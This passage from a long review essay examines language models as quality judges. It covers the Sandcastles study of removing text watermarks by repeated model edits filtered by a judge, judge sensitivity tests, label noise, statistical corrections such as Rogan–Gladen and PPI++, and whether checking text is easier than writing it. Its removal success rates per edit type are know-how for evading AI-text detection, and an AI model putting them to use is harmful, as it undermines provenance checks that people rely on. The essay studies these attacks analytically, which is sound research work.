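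InternLM approved all 289 finished texts, so its approval precision on them was about 40%, compared with 65.7% on the benchmark. Some of the drop probably comes from the longer runs, since benchmark texts had at most 20 edits and these had as many as 1,000. Some may come from selection, because the texts that lost their watermark probably changed the most.

The type of edit made a large difference to the readers:

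| Type of edit | Texts reviewed | At least as good as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 61 | 5 (8%) |
| Short phrases | 42 | 21 (50%) |
| One sentence at a time | 60 | 28 (47%) |
| Whole document | 126 | 63 (50%) |

InternLM approved about 80% of single-word changes, the highest rate for any type of edit, but people rejected almost all of the resulting texts. Perhaps each replacement looked acceptable, or nearly so, by itself, but hundreds of them together made the text clumsy or confused.

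InternLM did detect at least some of this damage. Its average score for the texts fell from 0.35 before editing to 0.03 afterwards. The rule for approving edits allowed a text's score to fall up to 0.46 below the original's, so most of that decline was permitted. For one kind of single-word edit, the average drop was between 0.43 and 0.46 for all three watermarks, very close to the limit. The scores seem to have fallen until they reached the limit and then stayed there.

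This looks like the small permitted loss γ that Zhang and colleagues suggested for relaxing their theorem, except that the loss was large enough for readers to notice. The 60% figure therefore depends on both the model and the threshold, and a stricter threshold would probably have lowered it for the same model.

The volunteers left comments on 19 of the 289 texts. They complained most often about factual mistakes and departures from the prompt, then about continuity. One prompt asked for a barista, but the story had a waitress. In other stories, a character's name changed partway through, or the couple met for the first time twice. One volunteer wrote "summit occurred in 2113 lol". Nineteen comments are too few to show how common each problem was, and in some of them the volunteers complained that both texts were bad. But in several, they described the kind of error in the dough answer,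 where a fluent sentence contradicts something the text needs to get right.

Zhang and colleagues reported only minor degradation from a similar procedure. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they ignored slight preferences in their averages, while the later study counts any preference for the original as degradation. The studies also used different judges as filters and different final raters, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from how preferences were scored.

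Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked whether the texts had been edited long enough to lose their connection to the originals, as the theorem requires. In all 4,555 tests, a model could tell which of two originals an edited text came from, though a few cases needed a stronger model. The judge alone therefore doesn't explain the low removal rate.

### How much weight the results can bear

The labels came from a small group of people. Several of the paper's coauthors rated the benchmark texts, and the volunteers who reviewed the finished texts mostly had scientific or technical backgrounds and no special training in language. Blind comparison protects against a deliberate preference for the original, but not against shared habits of judgment, such as a dislike of ornate phrasing.

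A more serious gap is that the paper doesn't report how often two raters agreed about the same text. On MT-Bench, two experts gave the same verdict on first answers only about 63% of the time when ties counted. Choosing between "preserved" and "degraded" is simpler than choosing among three verdicts, so agreement was probably higher here, but we don't know by how much. If two Sandcastles raters would have agreed on about 77% of the texts, the best judge matched people as well as they matched each other, but if they would have agreed on 95%, the judge was far behind.

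Noise in the human ratings also affects the review of finished texts. A rater who sees no real difference but picks a text anyway will choose the original about half the time, and each such choice counts as degradation. This could explain part of the 60%, but it can't easily explain the result for single-word edits, where people preferred the original in 56 of 61 cases.

Some of the originals, however, were poor. One watermark occasionally scattered capital letters through the text, and one of its outputs had more than 250 grammatical problems. The researchers kept such texts because they were real outputs of the watermark. They point out that editing is more likely to repair such a text than to damage it, so the share of preserved texts might have been lower if all the originals had been good.

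The samples for individual conditions are small. In the most successful condition, the watermark disappeared 74.7% of the time and readers approved 13 of the 20 texts they reviewed, for an adjusted success rate of 48.6%. With only 20 texts, the true approval rate could plausibly be between 43% and 82%, which would put the adjusted rate between 32% and 61%. The paper's statement that no approach succeeded more than half the time is therefore uncertain.

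That condition also shows a problem with the 10.5% average, which gives equal weight to all 21 conditions, including several that almost never worked. The average is a reasonable summary of how the procedure performs across many variations, but it is too low as an estimate of the risk to a watermark. An attacker would presumably use whatever worked best, so 48.6% is closer to the relevant figure.

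Results for particular watermarks need extra care because two of the labels appear to be swapped. KGW is Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green-list scheme, and SIR is a related scheme that chooses its lists based on the meaning of the preceding text. The table for the original texts gives an average detection score of 5.32 for KGW and 0.28 for SIR, but the table of removal results reverses them.

The first version is probably right. KGW's detector outputs a z-score, which should have a standard deviation of about 1 on text without a watermark. The scheme with the average of 5.32 had a standard deviation of 1.05 on such text, while the other scheme had 0.07. If the first version is right, the removal results listed for KGW and SIR are swapped. The overall averages and the figures above for each type of edit are the same either way.

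In a smaller slip, the text gives DiffOracle's approval precision as 70.9%, which the table lists as its F1. Two pairs of judges with different designs also have identical scores to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. None of this affects the judge with the highest F1 or InternLM, whose scores fit the test counts exactly.

The models are also old for the field. The four judges with the highest F1 were fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. Harel-Canada and colleagues expected that cheaper reasoning models might eventually become accurate enough to make removal practical. They also suggested a more pessimistic explanation for their results: checking a text may be harder for language models than writing one. The benchmark doesn't test this directly because it doesn't measure how well the same models write.

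### Replies and later work

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or rebuttal of Sandcastles, or results for newer judges on the same 239 texts. Several later papers are relevant to parts of the argument.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that no judge of computer code can work on every request. Its example is a request for a program that halts, where checking every possible answer would mean solving the halting problem, which is impossible. Most requests for programs involve some similar question about what the code will do. The argument is sound against a judge that never errs, but it has less force against one that is right about the programs people usually ask for, many of which plainly halt. It also doesn't apply directly to essays, where quality has no comparable formal definition.

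Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compared watermark-removal methods on 26,096 outputs. They counted a removal as a full success only if Prometheus, a grading model, also gave the finished text a high enough score. The method that removed watermarks most often did not have the highest rate of full success. This supports Harel-Canada and colleagues' view that removal rates are misleading without a check on quality.

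But Li and colleagues used a model for the check and had no independent human raters. The Sandcastles results give some reason for caution, since Prometheus 2 had an approval precision of 74.8% and an F1 of 66.7% there. The check also used a minimum score rather than a comparison with the original, so an excellent answer could become mediocre and still pass, while a poor answer could fail without having got any worse. On the main dataset, the same method came first at all three minimum scores they tried, so at least that result doesn't depend on which of the three they used.

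*Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* (2026) includes a small comparison of two newer judges, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, on 128 pairs of original and edited texts at each of several quality settings. Neither judge preferred the edited text in both presentation orders. That fits the Sandcastles labels, in which people preferred the edited text in only 13 of 795 cases. But the two judges differed on how often the original was better and how often the texts were tied. This difference matters for a filter, which approves the edit if the texts are tied and rejects it if the judge prefers the original.

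## The case for testing a judge on the job it will do

GPT-4 matched human experts at comparing chatbots, yet a fine-tuned GPT-4o approved 19% of the degraded texts in Sandcastles. These results don't conflict, because the tasks were different. One view is that a judge is a measuring instrument, and doing well at one job is weak evidence that it will do well at another. A kitchen scale accurate to five grams is precise enough to weigh flour but not three grams of yeast.

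Dev and colleagues prepared 16 records of AI agents' work that broke a set of grading rules and 16 that followed it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 correctly (81%), but Claude missed five violations and wrongly flagged one compliant record, while Gemini missed two and wrongly flagged four. With so few records, the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, Gemini is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to catch violations, even though the two models are equally accurate overall.

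A test also covers only the model and instructions used in it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* says that scores for single answers are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. An approval rule based on such scores therefore needs retesting whenever someone upgrades the judge.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues argue that researchers have tested judges thoroughly for invariance but never for sensitivity. "Never" is slightly too strong, since the rule-breaking records above are a test of sensitivity. But measuring both on the same judges, with small edits whose effect people have confirmed, seems to be new.

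A judge can be reliable under harmless edits without being sensitive to harmful ones, or the reverse, because the two properties are measured on different edits. A judge that never changes its verdict looks perfectly reliable, and one that changes it after every edit looks perfectly sensitive. Averaging the two scores doesn't help, since both of these useless judges would get 0.5.

Making a judge more consistent therefore does not necessarily make it more sensitive. Asking a judge five times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation, but it won't catch the change from "traps" to "releases" if the judge misses it every time.

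To measure both properties, Chen, Chen and colleagues tested judges on small edits to scientific claims. Seven types of edit made a claim go further than its evidence, either by broadening it (changing "some" to "all") or by making it firmer (deleting "may"). Five other types were meant to be harmless. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and a third supplied the judges. Three people then labelled all 478 edits without knowing which sentence was the original, and each pair of labellers agreed 85% of the time on average.

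The researchers kept an edit only if most of the annotators confirmed its intended effect, which left 246 harmful edits and 96 harmless ones. They dropped two types of harmless edit that added words or detail, because the annotators couldn't agree that the claim stayed the same. The remaining harmless edits changed only formatting, tone or word order, so the invariance scores come from a fairly easy test.

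The seven judges gave numerical scores, and the researchers applied their own cutoffs to turn these into verdicts. For each judge they used a cutoff that kept invariance at 0.90 or higher:

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
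| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

The high invariance is partly a result of how the researchers chose the cutoffs, so the main finding is in the sensitivity column. The judges changed their verdicts about six times as often after a harmful edit as after a harmless one, but they missed about two thirds of the harmful edits. The two judges with the highest invariance had the lowest sensitivity, so anyone who chose a judge by invariance alone would have picked one of the worst at detecting harmful edits.

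All seven judges were more sensitive to edits that made a claim broader than to edits that made it firmer, with average sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262. They caught 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, but only 21% of those that removed a hedge.

We can't infer from these figures how often judges miss damage in edited essays. The study covers only overclaiming in scientific statements, and a judge that ignores a missing "may" might still detect the error in the bread explanation. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better. The judges also appear to have scored each sentence separately, whereas the annotators saw the two versions side by side, which makes a small change much easier to spot.

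Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, suggest a first check that takes less work. They corrupt the input more and more heavily and test whether the judge's accuracy falls, as it should if the judge is using the input. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell on all four text datasets, where the task was to identify sentiment, but it fell significantly on only 49 of 138 tabular classification tasks. Some of the failures on tables may mean only that the model was already close to guessing, since its accuracy was generally lower on the tasks where noise made no difference. Passing the check is weak evidence too, because the text noise consisted of typing errors and missing or extra words, and a judge can react to all of these and still accept a false statement that is fluently written.

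### How good the human labels are

Any test of a judge against human ratings inherits the faults of the ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why raters give different answers: they may really disagree, make careless mistakes, or think more than one answer is reasonable but have to pick one.

The third reason can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 100 readers have to say whether the dough answer is still as good after "the dough swells" becomes "the dough gets bigger". Thirty think it is, 20 think it isn't, and 50 could accept either "yes" or "no". If those 50 all say "no" when they have to choose, the majority label is "degraded" by 70 to 30. A judge that could also accept either, but says "yes" when it has to choose, gets this item wrong even though its assessment matches that of half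 the readers.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for comments with more than one reasonable answer. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it.

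The same problem affects ties between an original and an edited text. As in Sandcastles, a tie can mean that the rater missed a difference, but it can also mean that the rater found gains and losses that seemed to cancel out. Recording ties separately, with several raters for each text, at least shows which labels are uncertain.

Someone still has to decide how many readers must object before a text counts as degraded. If three readers in ten think an edit did damage, the quality counts as preserved under a majority vote, but a careful publisher might disagree. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy choice, so two studies with different cutoffs could reasonably report different error rates for the same judge, even if they used the same ratings.

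A judge can also score well on a test set for the wrong reasons. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to guess which of two responses a test set's labels favoured, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Random guessing would match 50% of the labels. They report that the programs matched 54.7% on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% on MT-Bench. They describe this range as covering five public sets, but the fifth has no paired responses and so no comparable figure.

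The RewardBench result shows how hard the problem is to fix. The benchmark was designed to stop judges from scoring well by favouring long answers. As a result, the preferred response is usually the shorter one, so a judge that always picks the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time.

The MT-Bench figure makes GPT-4's 85% agreement with experts somewhat less impressive, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 relied on surface features. Longer answers may also be better, in which case the programs were picking up a sign of quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. The programs had also learned from each set's own labels. In the two cases where the researchers could try one on a different set, it agreed with the labels only slightly more than chance would predict (kappas of 0.157 and 0.109).

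The risk is much greater when labels come from how the texts were made, without anyone reading them. On one such set, the surface features alone got 99.6% of the pairs right. A test of edits could go wrong in the same way if, for example, the process that damaged the texts also tended to shorten them. Chen, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's score alongside the best score that surface features alone can achieve.

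### Correcting for a known error rate

A judge that agrees closely with people can still make large errors when estimating the share of degraded texts in a batch. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of texts can overestimate or underestimate the share by up to 15 percentage points. If it errs in opposite directions on two watermarks, it could rank them wrongly even when their true shares differ by almost 30 points.

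If the judge's error rates are known, it's possible to correct the total. Here recall means the share of degraded texts that the judge flags, and specificity means the share of preserved texts that it passes. (In the earlier example of 200 texts, recall referred to the preserved texts.) The judge's flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

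Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to model judges. Suppose recall is 0.70 and specificity is 0.85. If the judge flags 30% of a batch, the estimated share of degraded texts is 0.15 / 0.55, or 27%. If it flags 20%, the estimate is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. A one-third drop in the flagged rate therefore reduces the estimate by two thirds. At a flagged rate of 15% the estimate is zero, because this judge would flag 15% of a batch that contained no degraded texts.

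The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. When J is small, the correction magnifies any error in the flagged rate. The invented judge from the earlier example flagged 4 of 20 degraded texts and passed 171 of 180 preserved ones, so its J is 0.20 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.15. It flagged 6.5% of the texts, which the formula corrects to 10%, the true rate. If it had flagged 7.5%, the estimate would have been almost 17%.

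Even a poor judge can give a good average after correcting for its error rates, if those rates are known precisely and the batch is large. This is useful for measuring how much a watermark lowers text quality, but not for filtering, because the correction doesn't identify which texts are damaged.

Measuring a judge's error rates takes human labels. The judge in the earlier example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* has error rates of 30% and 10%. If it approves 30% of a very large batch, getting a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 labels.

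The same labels could instead be used to estimate the answer directly, without a judge. By the paper's calculation, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad texts is worth using only if it is right more than about 85% of the time. That threshold applies when half the texts are good, and it is higher for other mixtures. None of the seven judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

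### How many human labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference is a more efficient way to combine a judge with human labels. The judge rates the whole batch, and people rate a random sample from it. In its simplest form, the estimate is

judge's rate for the batch + (human rate for the sample − judge's rate for the sample)

Suppose a judge flags 30% of 10,000 edited texts. People read a random sample of 200 and find 25% degraded, while the judge flagged 32% of the same 200. The judge's rate was seven points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the batch is 30 − 7 = 23%. That is lower than the people's 25% because the judge flagged slightly more of the sample than of the batch, a sign that the sample was a little worse than average.

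That adjustment helps less when the judge is worse. A refined version, PPI++, makes a smaller adjustment when the judge's verdicts track the human ratings less closely, and uses the human ratings alone when the two are unrelated.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples even the simple version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes about three pairs of chatbots, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10% of the votes as known and estimated how often the first chatbot won. For some pairs, the 90% confidence interval from the uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 repetitions. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should have and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide,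 compared with 76 to 96 for the Rogan–Gladen formula.

PPI++ was clearly the better correction, but the judges don't seem to have contributed much. Each sample had about 40 to 50 human votes, and the standard formula for that many votes gives an interval about 23 to 26 points wide without a judge. The judges could add little information on these pairs because their estimated J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

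Dorner and colleagues prove a general limit on what a judge can contribute. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the human ones, then even with unlimited free verdicts the judge can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. The limit covers every method that is unbiased and treats the texts as interchangeable. The table below applies it to four judges. The correlation for the Sandcastles judge comes from the counts given earlier.

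| Judge | ρ² | Labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Invented judge from the 200-text example | 0.03 | 967 |
| Judge with the highest F1 on Sandcastles | 0.29 | 709 |
| Right on 90% of each kind, half the texts degraded | 0.64 | 360 |
| Right on 95% of each kind, half the texts degraded | 0.81 | 190 |

Raw agreement is again a poor guide to how many labels a judge would save. The invented judge agreed with people 87.5% of the time but would save only about 3% of the labels, while the Sandcastles judge agreed 77.4% of the time and would save up to 29%.

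Dorner and colleagues' main result is a limit on how much a judge can help evaluate new models that may be better than it is. If the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. For example, if a model succeeds on 90% of tasks, a judge could reach 90% agreement by approving every answer, but its verdicts would carry no information. A judge that reads the answers can be more informative, but at the same 90% agreement it still can't reduce the number of human labels by more than half.

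In their experiments, the possible savings were usually smaller than this. On MMLU's exam questions, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, they stayed below a factor of two for every chatbot. Using a judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings somewhat.

The factor of two depends on the assumption that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is much easier, a judge can save more, even when it evaluates a model better than itself.

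### Whether error rates carry over

Error rates measured on one kind of text may be wrong for another, and this affects the two corrections differently. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works if the new batch has a different proportion of degraded texts, as long as the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that situation if the human labels come from the old batch.

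But recall and specificity can change too. Suppose researchers measure a recall of 0.70 on texts with rewritten sentences, then use the judge on texts with single-word changes, where its recall is 0.40. If specificity is still 0.85 and half the new texts are degraded, the judge will flag 27.5% of them. With the old recall of 0.70, the formula gives an estimate of 23% degraded, less than half the true figure of 50%.

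Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case where the correction made things worse. Two judges graded answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points:

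| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared error rates, the formula put the wrong model far ahead, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals were at least about 100 points wide. PPI++ put the right model ahead but greatly overstated its lead.

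The usual reply is to measure the judge separately on each kind of text. Fiedler recommends reporting recall, specificity and J for every model compared, along with the difference in J. A large difference is a clear sign that the models shouldn't share error rates, but sharing them can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J, yet the formula with shared error rates still produced a gap of six to nine points between two models that were almost exactly equal. When J is low or unstable, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable answer.

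*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has a version for judges whose accuracy varies by type of output. For edited text, that could mean separate error rates for single-word changes and whole-document rewrites.

For measuring an average, the best answer to the objection is to draw the human-labelled sample at random from the batch being measured, so that nothing has to carry over from other texts. The drawback is that every new batch needs its own labels. At 200 labels for each of the 21 conditions in the main Sandcastles experiment, people would have had to rate 4,200 texts, whereas the volunteers reviewed 289.

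A filter is harder to test this way because its approvals determine which texts it judges next. In Sandcastles, DiffOracle beat InternLM on texts with at most 20 edits but appeared to do worse over runs of 150. A fair test of a filter would therefore have to include texts from late in a run, after the judge has approved many changes.

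## Is judging a text easier than writing it?

The hope that better models will make better judges depends on Zhang and colleagues' premise that checking is easier than producing. This could mean that checking is inherently easier, that a particular model checks better than it writes, or that checking improves as fast as writing from one generation of models to the next.

The theorem assumes that the attacker's model can recognize good text that it couldn't have written. The prediction that watermarks will become easier to remove also assumes that models' ability to judge text will improve as fast as their ability to write it. Even if models are better at judging than writing today, that could change if the faults in each new generation's texts become subtler faster than judges improve.

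### Problems with checkable answers

The strongest case for the general principle that checking an answer is easier than finding one comes from computer science. An example of the Hamiltonian cycle problem is planning a round trip that visits each of 50 towns exactly once, using only the roads on a map. Checking a proposed route means looking up 50 roads and confirming that no town appears twice. Finding a route could mean searching through about 3 × 10⁶² possible orders, and most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on every map. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the principle to this contrast between finding and checking, and to the distinction in psychology between recall and recognition.

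A model can also learn to check answers without learning to find them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for a type of judge that scores a response by how much more probable training has made it. Such a model can learn to score correct answers above wrong ones by a fixed margin while becoming at most a constant factor more likely to write a correct one. If that factor is 10, a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer can tell correct answers from wrong ones when its chance of writing one is still only one in 100 million.

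### Why essays are different

A route is easy to check because the same short list of checks works for every route. An essay can go wrong in many ways, and while one serious flaw is enough to reject it, approving it means ruling out all of them. Even with the 50 towns, checking loses its advantage if the question is whether a map has no such route at all, because computer scientists know of no comparably short check for that.

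A writer can also choose what to say. In the edited version of the sports story from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a football player took Interstate 35 to Indianapolis. A writer who isn't sure where that road goes can leave it out and produce an equally good story, but a judge has to know whether it goes to Indianapolis. Judging a text can therefore take more knowledge than writing a different one of the same quality.

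A judge of edits has an advantage over someone grading an essay from scratch because it can see the original. If an edit changes "traps" to "releases" in an explanation of why dough rises, a judge that assumes the original is correct can flag the edit for reversing the claim. This doesn't require knowledge of why dough rises. So checking could be as hard as writing for essays in general and still be easier for lightly edited ones. The original helps less as the edited text moves away from it.

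### Whether learning to write teaches criticism

Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that language models may find checking text harder than writing it because of how they are trained. A model first learns to predict the next token, which rewards plausible text whether or not it is true. Most of its training text is finished work, which rarely includes drafts with critical notes, such as one pointing out that the plot contradicts an earlier chapter. The model may therefore criticize text based on surface features, for example by treating complicated sentences as a sign of professionalism. Fluent writing also makes the remaining faults harder to see.

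They didn't test this explanation. They say the answer may depend on whether quality is just a matter of likelihood. If it is, a model that predicts text well already has a measure of quality. In their results, GPT-4o's text looked worse than Llama's by perplexity but better by reward score, which suggests that quality and likelihood are different. But they calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a stronger model's probabilities might track quality more closely.

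The argument also depends on models not learning criticism from anything else. The web is full of book reviews, code reviews and forum replies that correct other people's mistakes, and predicting what comes after "this is wrong because" takes some grasp of the error. Developers then train models further on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers. The judges in Sandcastles had already had training of this kind, so we can't tell from their mistakes what next-token prediction does by itself.

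If the problem is a lack of practice, more practice should help. The five or six points that the two Llama judges gained from fine-tuning are consistent with this, although the judges may only have learned those particular raters' thresholds.

### How researchers measure the gap

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported some of the first measurements. It compared models with people at producing outputs and at understanding them. The tests of understanding included choosing the right answer from a set and answering questions about a text the model had just written. The models could outdo people at producing outputs but fell short of them at understanding. This shows that a person who wrote as well as the models did would usually have been a better reader. It doesn't show that the models were worse at choosing an answer than at writing one, because the comparison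 is with people.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the "generation-verification gap" a definition that doesn't depend on people. In its simplest form, a model writes many answers, scores them itself and keeps the ones it scores highly:

gap = average quality of the answers it keeps − average quality of all its answers

They found that a version of this gap grew with the amount of computation used to train the model. This is evidence that larger models benefit more from checking their own work, at least on tasks like those they tested, where the right answer was known.

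A model can have a positive gap and still be a poor judge, though. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and it approves 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 28 right ones and 30 wrong ones, so 48% of what it keeps is right and the gap is eight points. This improves the model's average output, but it would work poorly as a filter against damaged text because half of the bad answers get through.

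Later results are mixed. *The Future of Facts* cites an experiment in which a Qwen-2 model showed no gap between producing and checking answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It also cites other work in which models seemed better at producing than at checking. It attributes the Qwen-2 result to the training data covering those facts well, and doesn't conclude that factual questions have no gap. Presumably a model that knows a fact thoroughly can recall it as easily as recognize it. The cases where models seemed better at producing involved a different kind of task, so they may have a different cause.

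The same paper describes a proposal that a model's skills at judging and writing converge as it repeatedly improves itself. Training a model to write text it already rates highly turns its skill at judging into skill at writing, so the gap shrinks. A newer model could then be better at judging text from older models without being any better at judging text from models of its own generation.

### What 21 judges show about progress

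Norman and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether newer models judge better. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. They used MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers labeled by which one is objectively correct.

| Benchmark | Pairs | What the label records | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
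|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Which answer an expert preferred | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which response the benchmark lists as better | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is correct | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Kappas from different test sets aren't directly comparable, but the judges' kappas are spread widely on JudgeBench and are all close together on MT-Bench. The judges' ranking also changes, with Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

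Models have also clearly improved on only one of the two benchmarks. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, released over about two years, had kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, but 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. One possible explanation is that models have become much better at recognizing correct answers and no better at recognizing good prose.

Norman and colleagues' raw agreement figures for MT-Bench leave out human ties, but their kappas probably include them. They put chance agreement at about one third, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%. That is far below its reported 84.9% but close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached on MT-Bench in 2023 with ties included.

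Something similar seems to have happened on JudgeBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% to 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.84 to 0.88). Two judges that match the same labels so closely should have nearly the same chance agreement, so both measures should rank them in the same order. One possible explanation is that the raw figure leaves out pairs the judge called a tie. The kappas are safer to use on both benchmarks.

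With ties counted, two human experts on MT-Bench agreed 63% of the time on first answers and 67% on follow-ups. If chance agreement is one third, these are kappas of about 0.45 and 0.51. Most of the 21 judges are already near that range, and the best is at the top of it. Even a large improvement would be hard to detect on MT-Bench, so the flat scores are weak evidence that judges of prose have stopped getting better.

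The rise on JudgeBench is good evidence that newer models are better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show that judging answers is easier than producing them. A model can judge two solutions to a mathematics problem by solving the problem itself, and newer models are better at mathematics. Norman and colleagues didn't measure how often each judge could answer the same questions unaided, which would be needed to separate the two abilities. They also turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of most of the newest models to keep the comparison even, so those models may judge better in ordinary use.

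### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are at the opposite extreme from mathematics, because nobody knows which proposal is better until someone does the research, and perhaps not even then. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models share experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about.

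The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher's preference 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none of them did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher 77% of the time.

For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the 77% figure takes each proposal's score separately from a researcher outside the original discussion, and it excludes ties. It may be a little low, since agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals. People fairly clearly have a lead over the models, but its size is uncertain because the models' scores have a margin of error of about ten points either way and the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals.

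People found the task hard as well. Before discussion, and with no filtering by confidence, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. The benchmark keeps the pairs on which people were most confident, and the models did poorly even on those.

Fable 5 improved when it had more time to reason, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. It still did much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same prompt. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different prompts, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models often did so anyway. Hiding the prompt raised their scores on the 18 same-prompt pairs by 17 points.

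That habit hurts a model on TASTE but would help it judge edited answers, because Q(x, y) measures how well a response answers its prompt. Some of the models' shortfall is therefore weak evidence of how they would judge ordinary text.

A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The reader calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, and said that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The published schedule supports the ten-minute figure, since it allowed 150 minutes of reading and discussion for every 15 proposals. More time might raise both scores, but it isn't clear which would rise more.

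Models seem to do much better at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a separate program to write the code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The difference from the TASTE results may have more to do with feedback than with any general advantage of producing over judging. A model in TasteVal gets the result of each experiment before it designs the next, while a judge in TASTE has only a written plan. Choosing the next experiment also involves judging which of several ideas is most promising.

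### What would settle it for ordinary prose

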